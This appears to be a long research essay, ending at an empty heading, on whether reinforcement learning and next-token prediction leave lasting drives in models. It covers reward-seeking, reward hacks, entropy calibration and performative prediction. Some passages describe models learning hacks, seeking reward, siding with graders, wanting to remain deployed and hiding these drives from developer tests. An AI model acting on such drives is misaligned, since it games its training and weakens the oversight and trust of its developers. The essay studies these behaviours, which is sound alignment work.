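Suppose half of a model's answers to maths problems include a second check. Checked answers are right 80% of the time and the others 60%. If a training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.1, it must multiply the probability of every wrong answer by about 0.77 to keep the total at 1. The share of answers with a check then rises from 50% to 51.7%, even though answers aren't rewarded for including a check. If every answer were right, they would all get the same reward, and the share would stay the same. Reaching the maximum reward therefore stops training from strengthening a habit but doesn't remove the habit.

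Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. When they were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. One of three did so at 50%, and none did at 10% or 25%. The equation's estimates of the change, averaged over the runs, were within 0.016 of the measured values.

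When trained without suggestions, the model learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly. A model following suggestions that were right 75% of the time would have scored only about 75% in training, so the runs with those suggestions probably ended well short of the maximum. The models from those runs kept deferring to suggestions and so gave wrong answers when the suggestions were wrong, which is the opposite of a lasting push towards the quantity they were trained to maximize.

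The same researchers tracked features of a larger model's internal activity while it trained on school maths problems. The features that initially correlated with right answers generally grew for three to five updates and then levelled off, even though accuracy kept improving.

The Price equation accounts for changes between two versions of a model, but it doesn't forecast them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast them. In its equation, the reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts. With rewards of 0 and 1, that deviation is 0.5 for a model that succeeds half the time, 0.1 at 99% and zero at 100%. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. They could also predict how each behaviour would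 change by combining its frequency before reinforcement learning with its advantage under the reward.

### The starting model's influence

The frequency of a behaviour before reinforcement learning matters because training can only reinforce what the model actually does. The research group Geodesic shows how this plays out in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, using a model that chooses between a few strategies. Each training step changes the logit of a strategy in proportion to

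probability of the strategy × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a model completes a task out of a wish to help 20% of the time, completes it equally well to please its grader 10% of the time, and fails the other 70%. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0. Both successful strategies have the same advantage over the average, but the helpful one is twice as common, so its logit rises twice as fast. Solving the equation for this starting point gives a growing lead:

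| Failure rate | Helpful successes for each grader-pleasing success |
|---|---|
| 70% (start) | 2 |
| 1% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 43 |

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that in this type of model, when several strategies earn the highest reward, a more common strategy's lead over a less common one always grows. Training can bring the failure rate close to zero but never exactly to zero, so the lead never stops growing. This effect strengthens whichever successful strategy was ahead at the start, so if the 20% and 10% were swapped, pleasing the grader would win by the same margins.

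Chance can also decide which strategy training favours, because real training uses a limited number of attempts. Geodesic simulated training with two equally good strategies that started at the same probability. Different runs ended up favouring different strategies, especially with small batches and large training steps.

A model can be slow to learn a higher-reward strategy if it rarely tries that strategy early in training. Geodesic compares honest work that succeeds on 80% of tasks with a hack that always earns the full reward. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to do the work honestly, and further training then teaches it the hack, which earns 0.2 more on average. This switch depends on honest work falling short of the maximum reward, because the hack would have no advantage if honest work always succeeded.

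Geodesic also simulated two motives that lead to the same actions in training but different ones elsewhere. Training success followed the same curve whichever motive was more common at the start, so a developer couldn't have used the score to tell the runs apart. Good behavior continued outside training only in runs where the better motive was more common at first. The simulations included only a handful of strategies, and Geodesic does not present them as proof that language models behave the same way.

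*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that salient features of the training tasks also drove which goals agents carried over. Brown and Young trained agents on more than 100 different task sequences and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If a model rarely thinks about reward at the start, the head-start effect works against reward-seeking. A toy model from 2026, *Physics of RL*, shows how varied training could overcome this. It divides attempts at a task into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and acts on it, and all the others. The expected reward is

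R = p·r + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, r is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest. The post calls l the "local skill", because it comes from know-how that works in one environment, meaning one kind of task with its own grader. The "skill gap" is r − l.

Suppose p is 1%, r is 0.6 and l is 0.4. Training favours reward-seeking because it earns more, but the model spends 99% of its practice on the local skill. If the local skill catches up, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading. In a single environment, reward-seeking therefore wins only if the local skill improves slowly or the model very quickly gets better at seeking reward.

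Training a model in many environments gives reward-seeking an advantage if it transfers between them and skills specific to one environment don't. Working out what a grader will reward could help with code, maths and web browsing, but knowing the layout of one website helps only on that website.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1 in 1,000 attempts is initially reward-seeking. Under Geodesic's rule, a rare strategy spreads slowly at first, because it seldom occurs in training and each reinforcement changes a small probability only slightly. If the first doubling takes 5,000 attempts, the next takes about 2,500 and the one after that about 1,250, and reward-seeking becomes the main strategy after roughly 10,000. Suppose also that reward-seeking keeps its full advantage in each environment until the local skill catches up, after 1,000 attempts there.

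Reward-seeking levels off at a frequency of about 1 in 900 when a developer runs 12,000 attempts in one environment, but it becomes the dominant behavior when the developer spreads those attempts over twelve environments. If reward-seeking started at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, it would take roughly a hundred environments, instead of ten, for it to become dominant.

*Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the critical diversity. In its simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the critical diversity by about the same factor. The absolute numbers mean little, because the author rescaled the distances between environments to keep the simulations manageable.

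The post's hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The invented example shows how this could happen even if the total amount of training stays the same. Each environment gets fewer attempts, so local skills get less practice, while a general strategy can learn from all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. The paper checks the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

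The result for reward-seeking depends heavily on the assumption that thinking about reward helps at first. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that a reward-seeking model may still need the local skill to solve the task. If so, thinking about the grader only adds work. The commenter noted that arithmetic also generalizes well without being reward-seeking. Similar reasoning would favour any widely useful habit, including trying again after an error. That gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of tenacious agents.

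### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research argues that if reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that works throughout training, several related goals are plausible too. It calls models with such goals fitness-seekers. One model might care about the total reward on the current task, and another only about the rewards that follow its current action. If the grader gives a single reward at the end, the two behave identically in training. A third model might want to be the version the company deploys, even if that means getting less reward.

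Developers could distinguish some of these drives by credibly offering a model control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, while one that wants to stay in use should refuse, since it can expect the developers to withdraw a model that accepts. Training against the models that accept might therefore leave developers with models whose drives are harder to detect.

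In deployment there may be no reward to seek. Redwood Research suggests that a fitness-seeker might act as though it were still in training, however strong the evidence against this, or might give more weight to its other motives as it becomes more confident that training is over. Even a model that keeps imagining a grader need not keep working forever, because it may expect the grader to ignore anything it does after the task is done.

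An open-ended reward also doesn't have to produce an open-ended motive. Some training methods limit how much one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Beyond that limit, more reward doesn't reinforce the action further, so Redwood Research thinks a model might come to care about reward only up to a point. Dividing each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group of attempts has a similar effect, because it caps the advantage however much more that attempt earned than the others.

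But a bounded motive isn't necessarily safe, because satisfying it can make another motive more important. Redwood Research describes a model that wants influence and, having been deployed, has little more to gain in the near term. Since that desire is mostly satisfied, a weak interest in long-term influence could have more effect on the model's choices.

### From an unreached target to an unsatisfied model

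To remain unsatisfied, a model in use must represent some quantity and compare the current amount with a standard it hasn't met, and that comparison must affect its actions strongly enough to override its instructions. A shortfall in training doesn't provide this mechanism. A thermostat in a draughty house has a simple version of it, comparing the current temperature with a set one and keeping the boiler on while the house is too cold. The coin model that predicts 60% has no such mechanism and will go on predicting 60% however many tosses it is given.

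Even a model with such a mechanism might not use the training target as its standard. An agent trained with an unlimited profit reward might aim to beat last month's profit, which is an achievable goal. Another agent might learn to earn as much as possible, even though it always received the maximum reward on its training tasks.

That last case is a problem for the claim that unreached targets cause the dissatisfaction. In *Physics of RL*, training continues until the model stops improving, and attempts of either kind can earn a perfect score. Reward-seeking can still prevail over the other kind, and the model would then keep seeking reward after training even though it had reached its target. The Qwen models that learned to follow suggestions probably fell well short of their target, yet they showed no sign of such a drive.

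Limited evidence from a large model also suggests that distance from the target does not produce reward-seeking. If it did, we would expect reward-seeking to decrease as the model improved. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 sided with its grader more at later stages of training, when it was presumably better at earning reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect in another model.

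The distance between a model's performance and its target still matters indirectly, because as long as the model sometimes fails, training keeps strengthening whatever distinguishes its successes from its failures. That might be persistence on difficult tasks, or cheating on tasks that honest work can't fully solve. An unreachable target can prolong this process, but so can reachable targets if developers replace solved tasks with new ones.

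An experiment could separate the effect of the target from the effect of longer training. Researchers could train two copies of the same model to run simulated shops, rewarding both in proportion to profit but capping one copy's reward at $100 of profit. The capped copy would stop learning once all its attempts earned at least $100, so they would need to give it new shops until both copies had learned from the same number of informative attempts. They could then ask both to charge the lowest prices that cover costs. If both overcharged, the lack of a cap would not be the explanation. If only the uncapped copy overcharged, the lack of a cap would have made a difference, but perhaps only by teaching a habit of charging more. To show a broader drive, that copy would also have to push for more in tasks unrelated to shops.

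## Do text predictors steer towards predictable text?

A base model is the simplest place to look for a drive left over from an unreachable objective, because developers trained it only to predict text. If that training left a drive for low loss, it should show when the model generates text, because the words it produces affect what it has to predict next.

Suppose web pages with a certain opening continue as a numbered list half the time and as a story half the time. A model's loss averages 0.5 nats per token on the lists and 3 on the stories. A model that only predicts will write lists and stories equally often, and if the lists and stories are equally long, its text will average 1.75 nats per token. A model with a drive for low loss would write more lists, and the average would fall towards 0.5. Its text would then be more predictable to it than human text is.

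### Entropy calibration

Cao and colleagues measured both sides of this comparison. They call a model entropy calibrated if

entropy of the model's own text = log loss on human text

The log loss is the ordinary prediction loss, the average of −ln q. The entropy is the same average, taken over tokens sampled from the model's own probabilities.

The coin that lands heads 70% of the time shows how the two sides can differ without any drive.

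| Model's probability of heads | Loss on real tosses (nats) | Entropy of the tosses it writes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.632 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.325 |

The 60% model writes less predictable tosses than the real ones because it underestimates the coin's bias, and the 90% model writes more predictable ones because it overestimates the bias. Low entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model has a drive for predictable text, but high entropy is evidence against one.

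The researchers tested base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with 0.4 billion to 72 billion weights. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories from a creative-writing forum and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each. The researchers gave each model the first 128 tokens of a text, and the model then wrote up to 1,024 tokens.

On the human continuations, loss stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. On the models' own continuations, entropy rose with length and was well above the loss on the human ones. Base models therefore wrote text that was less predictable to them than human text, which is the opposite of what a drive for low loss would produce.

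Larger models did little better on prose. Cao and colleagues fitted the gap between entropy and loss as a power of model size, and compared the exponents with those predicted by a simple theory:

| Text | Older families | Newer families | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | about 0 | about −0.13 | +0.09 |
| Stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

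Across the families, the exponent averages about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model with ten times as many weights would still have 89% of the gap on prose but only half of it on code.

The models could produce very predictable text. One sample from Qwen2.5-14B, a long list of storm names, has an entropy of 0.55 nats per token. Another, which reads like an encyclopedia entry for an episode of *The Office*, has 0.07. The readable samples have about 2.5 nats per token, and the incoherent ones have 5 or more. A model with a strong drive for low loss could have kept listing storms until the program stopped it.

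### Errors that build up

The usual explanation for the rising entropy is that errors accumulate. During training, the model always reads human text, even after a bad prediction. When it writes, it reads its own earlier tokens, so one strange word makes the next prediction harder and a second strange word more likely. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* distinguishes this problem, which arises when the model generates text, from problems that arise in training.

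Cao and colleagues' theory simplifies this to a model that stores how often each token appeared in training. If it writes a token that appeared only once, it derails, and everything after that has high entropy. Suppose the chance of derailing is 1 in 1,000 at each token and derailing raises entropy by 3 nats. After 500 tokens, 39% of texts have derailed, and the average entropy is 1.2 nats higher than at the start.

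More training data makes derailing rarer, but the improvement depends on how many rare tokens the data contain. If the token ranked i in frequency appears in proportion to 1/i^α, the chance of writing a token seen only once changes as

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the number of training tokens. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3. For prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because a larger collection of prose keeps bringing in new rare words. The fit with the measured exponents is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets.

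Braverman, Chen and colleagues found the effect in all four of the older language models they tested in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next words. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long texts, equivalent to a rise of about 0.95 nats per token. They also proved that a small average error per token permits a large difference in entropy over a long text. Their upper limit on that difference grows with the square root of the text's length, so a text a hundred times as long allows about ten times the difference.

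One of Braverman and colleagues' proposed corrections lowers the probability of words that would leave the next word more uncertain. Cao and colleagues extend this to the uncertainty of all the remaining text. They prove that, with a good enough estimate of that uncertainty, the correction removes the miscalibration without raising the loss on human text. Their procedure is too slow to use, but their result implies that base models give too little weight to predictable continuations, even by the standard of their own training objective.

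A model could have a weak preference for predictable text even if entropy rises over a passage. For example, if errors add 1 nat by the end of the passage and the preference removes 0.1, the measured entropy still rises by 0.9. Ruling this out would require comparing models with people at individual points where the text could become more or less predictable, such as by checking whether a model starts a numbered list more often than people do.

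*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the internal activity of a base model, Llama-3.1-70B, varies in an orderly way with how surprising the last token was and how uncertain the next one is. The model therefore has information about its own uncertainty, which a drive for predictability would need, but this doesn't mean that it uses the information to choose what to write.

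In the same study, this model's entropy stayed roughly flat as it wrote, although Cao and colleagues' results suggest it should rise. This result comes from only 20 continuations, so it is weak evidence against their larger study. Neither study found the fall in entropy that a drive for low loss would cause.

### When the decoder does the minimizing

A frozen base model can produce extremely predictable text if the decoder, the program that turns its probabilities into tokens, searches for such text. If the decoder always picks the most probable token, the 70% coin model writes heads every time. The average loss on that sequence is 0.357 nats, far below the coin's entropy of 0.611, and the sequence looks nothing like real tosses. The model's weights are the same as when the decoder drew tosses at random and got tails 30% of the time.

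In human writing, a sentence that has already appeared twice in a row often belongs to a chorus or a list, so a third appearance is fairly likely. A decoder that always takes the most probable continuation writes the sentence again, which makes a fourth appearance even more likely, and this feedback can trap it in a loop. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) made this failure widely known and proposed drawing each token at random from only the most probable ones, which avoids both the loops and the rare tokens that derail a text.

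G. and Lindsey observed the feedback in their base model by changing the temperature, a decoder setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. At low temperatures, the decoder filled the context with unsurprising tokens and the model's predictions became more confident, so its entropy fell as it wrote. At a high temperature, its entropy rose. This pressure towards predictability arises at run time, and an operator can remove it by changing the temperature.

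### Why tuned models write more predictable text

Instruction tuning can reverse the sign of the gap between the entropy of a model's own text and its loss on human text. In the Qwen2.5 family, Cao and colleagues found that tuning lowered the entropy and raised the loss. Both changes were larger in larger models, and the largest ended up with less entropy than loss. Tuning seemed to have the opposite effect on Llama 3, though the researchers suspect a fault in how their software split that model's text into tokens.

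Other studies found that tuned models are unusually confident about their own writing. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions tuned on human preferences. When a tuned model continued its own text, its top choice of token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for base models. On human text, the tuned models were slightly less confident than the base models and predicted it worse, even after further training on similar text.

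That pattern is hard to explain as a leftover from the prediction objective. If the narrowing came from an unreached loss floor, it should be clearest in base models, which are trained only on prediction, and it should not come with worse prediction of human text. Something in the later training must be responsible.

One possible reason that models' output narrows is that developers tune them on polished responses, which resemble each other more than web pages do. G. and Lindsey compared the entropy of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, on its own text and on other models' text at successive stages of training. The base model's entropy was essentially the same on both. A gap appeared after training on example responses, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. The gap spread to other formats after preference training and widened after reinforcement learning. The narrowing therefore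 began before the model had received any reward.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) also attributes the narrowness to a small set of response templates. Banning some of the tokens those templates rely on lowered the tuned Qwen-2.5-7B's score by 48.1% but raised the base version's by 7.1%.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's outputs further even when the reward has nothing to do with predictability. In Geodesic's toy model, two strategies earn equal rewards, but the more common one's lead grows from 2:1 to 43:1, and the entropy of the choice between them falls from 0.64 to 0.11 nats. G. and Lindsey cite work in which some common training methods lowered entropy even when the rewards were random. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) tested methods that counteract the fall in entropy, and they usually improved accuracy as well. If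 lower entropy earned the reward, preventing it should have reduced accuracy.

A preference for safe text is a third possibility. In late 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Murphy and a co-author asked models to choose at random between a friendly sentence and a toxic one, labelled A and B. They measured only the probabilities of the two letters, over more than a thousand prompts. The base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference, while three of the four tuned versions favoured the letter of the friendly sentence. The tuned models may have anticipated having to write the toxic sentence, or they may have rated a letter lower because it appeared next to offensive words. In either case, the experiment tested responses to toxicity, and a preference for harmless text need not be a preference for predictable text. A test could distinguish the two by including a string of random digits, which is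 harmless but hard to predict.

Li and colleagues offer the explanation closest to a drive. They argue that anyone who carries out a long plan has to make their future actions predictable, and that tuned models do this by returning to fixed points in a response. They sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, and on average a quarter of the responses to a prompt shared a passage about a sentence long. G. and Lindsey found a similar pattern in the choice of topics. Asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a tuned model chose from far fewer foods than the base model did. When the researchers started the tuned model's answer with a food they had chosen, the model's entropy rose.

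These results fit a model that has settled what it will say, and they don't require one that values being predictable. A person who has decided to talk about haggis can easily predict their next sentence, without having chosen haggis for that reason. G. and Lindsey's measurements support the more modest reading. They appended a token to a text and measured how the model's entropy changed:

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

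where H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change in entropy, S is how surprising the token was, and a and β come from the fit. For tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, S equals H on average, so the first term averages to zero and β gives the typical change. It was close to zero for the base model on web text, and for the tuned model on the same text. At the start of a chat response it was strongly negative, so the tuned model became more certain even after a token of ordinary surprise. But the researchers chose the tokens in this experiment. The result shows that certainty grows once a response is under way, and leaves open whether the model would pick a token for the certainty it brings.

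### The random-letters test

A forum user tried a more direct test on chatbots in 2024. The user claimed to be thinking of either 1 or 0 and asked the model to guess which. In one version, the model had to write "1" to guess 1 and "zero" to guess 0. In the other, it had to write a string of random letters to guess 0. A model that steers towards predictable text should guess 1 more often in the second version.

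GPT-4 guessed both numbers about equally often in the first version and never produced random letters in the second. Gemini Advanced behaved much the same way, with some bias in the first version. Claude 3 gave both answers in the first version but wrote random letters every time in the second.

The user regenerated each variant of the prompt only ten times, but chance is unlikely to explain such lopsided results. If a model were choosing evenly between two answers, the probability of ten identical guesses in a row would be about 1 in 500. However, Claude's result is just as lopsided in the wrong direction. All three models had also been tuned extensively, and their developers had not published the details, so the test is weak evidence about what prediction training leaves behind.

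Ordinary decoder settings could also produce GPT-4's result. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among a hundred tokens that could begin a random string. A temperature of 0.7 raises the odds of "1" against any one of those tokens from 100 to 1 to about 720 to 1, so "1" comes up 88% of the time. Ten in a row would then happen in more than a quarter of trials. This doesn't affect the first version of the prompt, because two single answers at 50% each stay at 50% at any temperature.

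A better test would use a base model and read its probabilities directly, so that no decoder is involved. The prompt could contain many past rounds of a game in which players said A or B equally often. The same sentence would always follow A, and random letters would follow B. If the model then gave A a probability well above 50%, and favoured B as strongly when the researchers swapped the labels, that would be evidence of steering. In a post, Murphy and coauthors proposed testing whether base models steer towards predictable text, but they had not run the experiment, and a controlled version still seems to be missing.

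The post also suggests looking for a rare symbol that leads to very predictable text. Suppose a strange symbol follows the word "this" once in 10,000 uses, and an endless run of the letter a always follows the symbol. Writing the symbol adds 9.2 nats of loss, and the letters after it add almost none. If ordinary text adds 3 nats per token, writing the symbol gives a lower total loss by the fourth token. A model that minimized its total loss over the passage would therefore write the symbol, while a plain predictor would write it only once in 10,000 times.

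### Preparing for later tokens

Language models look ahead in some ways, but this doesn't necessarily mean they steer towards predictable text. In the comments on Murphy's post, *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, Gwern pointed out that a model can't choose well between "a" and "an" without some idea of the word that follows. Given a description of a fierce orange animal from India, GPT-3 preferred "a", as "tiger" requires. Murphy and coauthors replied that inferring the later word helps with the current prediction, so the model doesn't sacrifice accuracy on the current token to predict later ones better.

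Training can also reward computation that only helps a model predict later tokens. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, stores intermediate results at every token and can use them in later predictions. The gradient from a later token's loss flows back through those results, so training makes them more useful for later predictions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and retrieves the tower's location at once, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

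In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much this preparation matters. They trained one copy of a small GPT-2 model normally and blocked the gradient from later tokens to earlier computation in another. The second copy could still use its earlier results, but training never shaped them to help with later tokens.

| GPT-2 model | Loss (nats per token) |
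|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| No gradient to earlier computation | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 nats, and preparation accounts for only 0.12 of them, so most of what helps later predictions is a by-product of making the current one. Wu and colleagues found that preparation mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights, and was essential in an artificial task designed to require it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that small models trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared much further ahead.

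This preparation doesn't create an incentive to steer towards predictable text, because the training text is already written and a prediction can't change what comes next. For the web pages that continue equally often as a list or a story, a model that gives each a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.693 nats at the branch. Raising the probability of a list, the more predictable continuation, to 80% increases that loss by 0.22 nats, to 0.916. Half the pages still continue as stories, so the loss on later text doesn't fall, and training pushes the probability back to 50%.

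The same weights can therefore learn to prepare for a difficult passage without learning to avoid it. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* showed this with a model that makes two predictions from one shared internal summary. If the summary's capacity is limited, training may make the first prediction less accurate to improve the second. But training never pushes the first prediction towards answers that would make the second one easier, because the second always starts from the true first answer.

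This argument depends on the text being independent of the model. The post notes that this assumption weakens as developers train on text that models wrote, and it fails when a predictor's outputs help determine the outcomes it is scored on.

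## What happens when prediction error is used to choose actions

A model trained on stored text can't change the lowest loss achievable on that text. But if a model's outputs influence what it must predict next, some outputs make a lower loss achievable than others. Training can favour those outputs, but only if it credits them for the easier predictions that follow. Many systems influence their own future data without being trained this way.

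### Forecasts that change the outcome

A bank that predicts that a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions of this kind performative, and illustrate them with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose that announcing a probability q of heads gives the coin a true probability of

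f(q) = 0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5)

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. A forecast of 70% makes heads come up 74% of the time, so it is slightly too low. The only accurate forecast is 75%. But a forecast of 83% has the lowest expected squared error, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time, because it makes the coin more predictable and this reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Perdomo and colleagues call the 75% forecast performatively stable, because retraining on the resulting tosses would not change it, and the 83% forecast performatively optimal.

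Several forecasts can be accurate at once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with readers who withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. In their example,

f(q) = q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The table gives the average prediction loss for four forecasts.

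| Announced probability | Actual probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

The first three forecasts are all accurate, but the loss is much lower for the two extreme ones. The loss is lowest for a forecast of about 97%, which exaggerates the risk and helps cause the run.

Whether a learner ends up at 97% depends on how it learns. Suppose the newspaper retrains its AI after each forecast to match how often runs followed. If the first forecast is 70%, runs follow 71.8% of the time, so the next forecast is 71.8%, and the forecasts climb towards 90% and stay there. If the first forecast is 50%, runs follow 47.6% of the time, and the forecasts fall towards 10%. The outcome depends on the first forecast, but retraining never reaches 97%.

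The gradient shows why. If z is the logit of the forecast and f′(q) is the rate at which the true probability changes with the forecast, the full slope of the loss with respect to z is

(q − f(q)) − q(1 − q) × z × f′(q)

The first part is the ordinary gradient, which treats the outcome as given, and the second is the credit for changing the outcome. At a forecast of 90%, the first part is zero and the second is about −0.13, so training on both parts would push the forecast higher even though it is already accurate. Prediction training on stored text includes only the first part.

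Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast does not get the best score. With two possible outcomes, a rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, but it penalizes the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No rule can guarantee this closeness with three or more outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens.

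The same study used simulations with five outcomes and a quadratic score to estimate the size of the error. Over 948 random cases, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

Retraining doesn't always converge to a stable forecast, however. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the forecast has a small enough influence on the outcomes it predicts, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to any learner that minimizes regret, meaning that over time it does about as well as the best single choice in hindsight.

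### An outer loop can supply the missing credit

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests in which a learner could improve its score by changing its future data. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step. If the other number normally has a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes 1 at the next step. Plain gradient descent almost never exploited this, because the gradient at each step includes the error added by the bad guess but not the later reduction.

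Another test was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which gives each action credit only for its immediate reward. Ordinary policy-gradient training then produced agents that defected, as intended.

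The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Many learners began sacrificing their current score to get easier data, even though the loss and the reward stayed the same. The effect was stronger in larger populations and with more frequent copying.

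This can happen without any learner planning it. A learner that happens to guess above 0.5 faces an easier problem at the next step and scores well, so the outer loop copies its weights. This rewards the learner's influence on its next problem, which the inner loop does not reward.

A longer time horizon was only part of the explanation. When a different outer loop adjusted the weights to raise total reward over a set number of steps, agents cooperated only if that number was greater than one, but population-based training could produce cooperation even with a single step between copyings. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when agents are compared. The same correlation distorted Q-learning's estimates of the value of each action. Q-learning had no outer loop and a discount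 factor of zero, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

Moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step largely solved the problem in both tests, because each learner's sacrifice then benefited the next learner. In small populations with very frequent copying, however, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

This remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, in which showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it changed readers' interests faster and by a larger amount. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed interests more than ordinary training did, but only when accuracy was above 60%.

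These learners were very simple, and in the two small tests the whole effect depended on one or two stored numbers. The experiments show that selection can favour learners that influence future data, but they don't test whether a learner that acquires this habit will also show it in unrelated tasks.

### Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave agents the full credit on purpose. Each agent keeps a statistical model of the situations it has met in the current episode, and its reward for reaching a new situation is

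reward = ln p(situation)

where p is the probability, or probability density, that this model assigns. This is the prediction loss with its sign reversed, so familiar situations earn more. Training maximizes the total over the episode.

In Tetris, this reward was enough to produce near-perfect play, with no deaths after long training. Clearing rows keeps the game familiar because nearly empty boards look much alike, while high piles of blocks vary widely. Agents in the shooting game Doom learned to dodge fireballs, and simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff.

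The agents also accepted more surprise in the short term to reduce it later. In a simulated haunted house, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. Agents that learned to search for the doors met more unfamiliar situations at first and far fewer afterwards. They discovered this strategy only when the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

How long a surprise-minimizing agent keeps working depends on its environment. In Tetris, new blocks keep falling, so the agent always has more disorder to correct. Berseth and colleagues note that in a world where nothing happens unless the agent acts, it can minimize surprise by doing something trivial.

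Philosophers and neuroscientists have a similar argument about brains. According to the free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, organisms act to keep surprise low. One objection is that an animal could then do best by sitting in a dark room forever. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that there must be more to perception and action than reducing surprise.

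Defenders reply that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an animal's situation is in itself from how unpredictable it is given the animal's expectations, which evolution and learning have shaped. An animal that expects food and water would find long confinement in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find it surprising.

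This reply answers the objection, but expectations that include being fed function as preferences, so the principle of minimizing surprise no longer predicts by itself what an animal will do. In an experiment with the Tetris agent, the goal also came from the expectation. When Berseth and colleagues started the agent's record with a picture of a checkerboard, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble a checkerboard, although the reward formula was the same as before.

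### Agents held by an unpredictable screen

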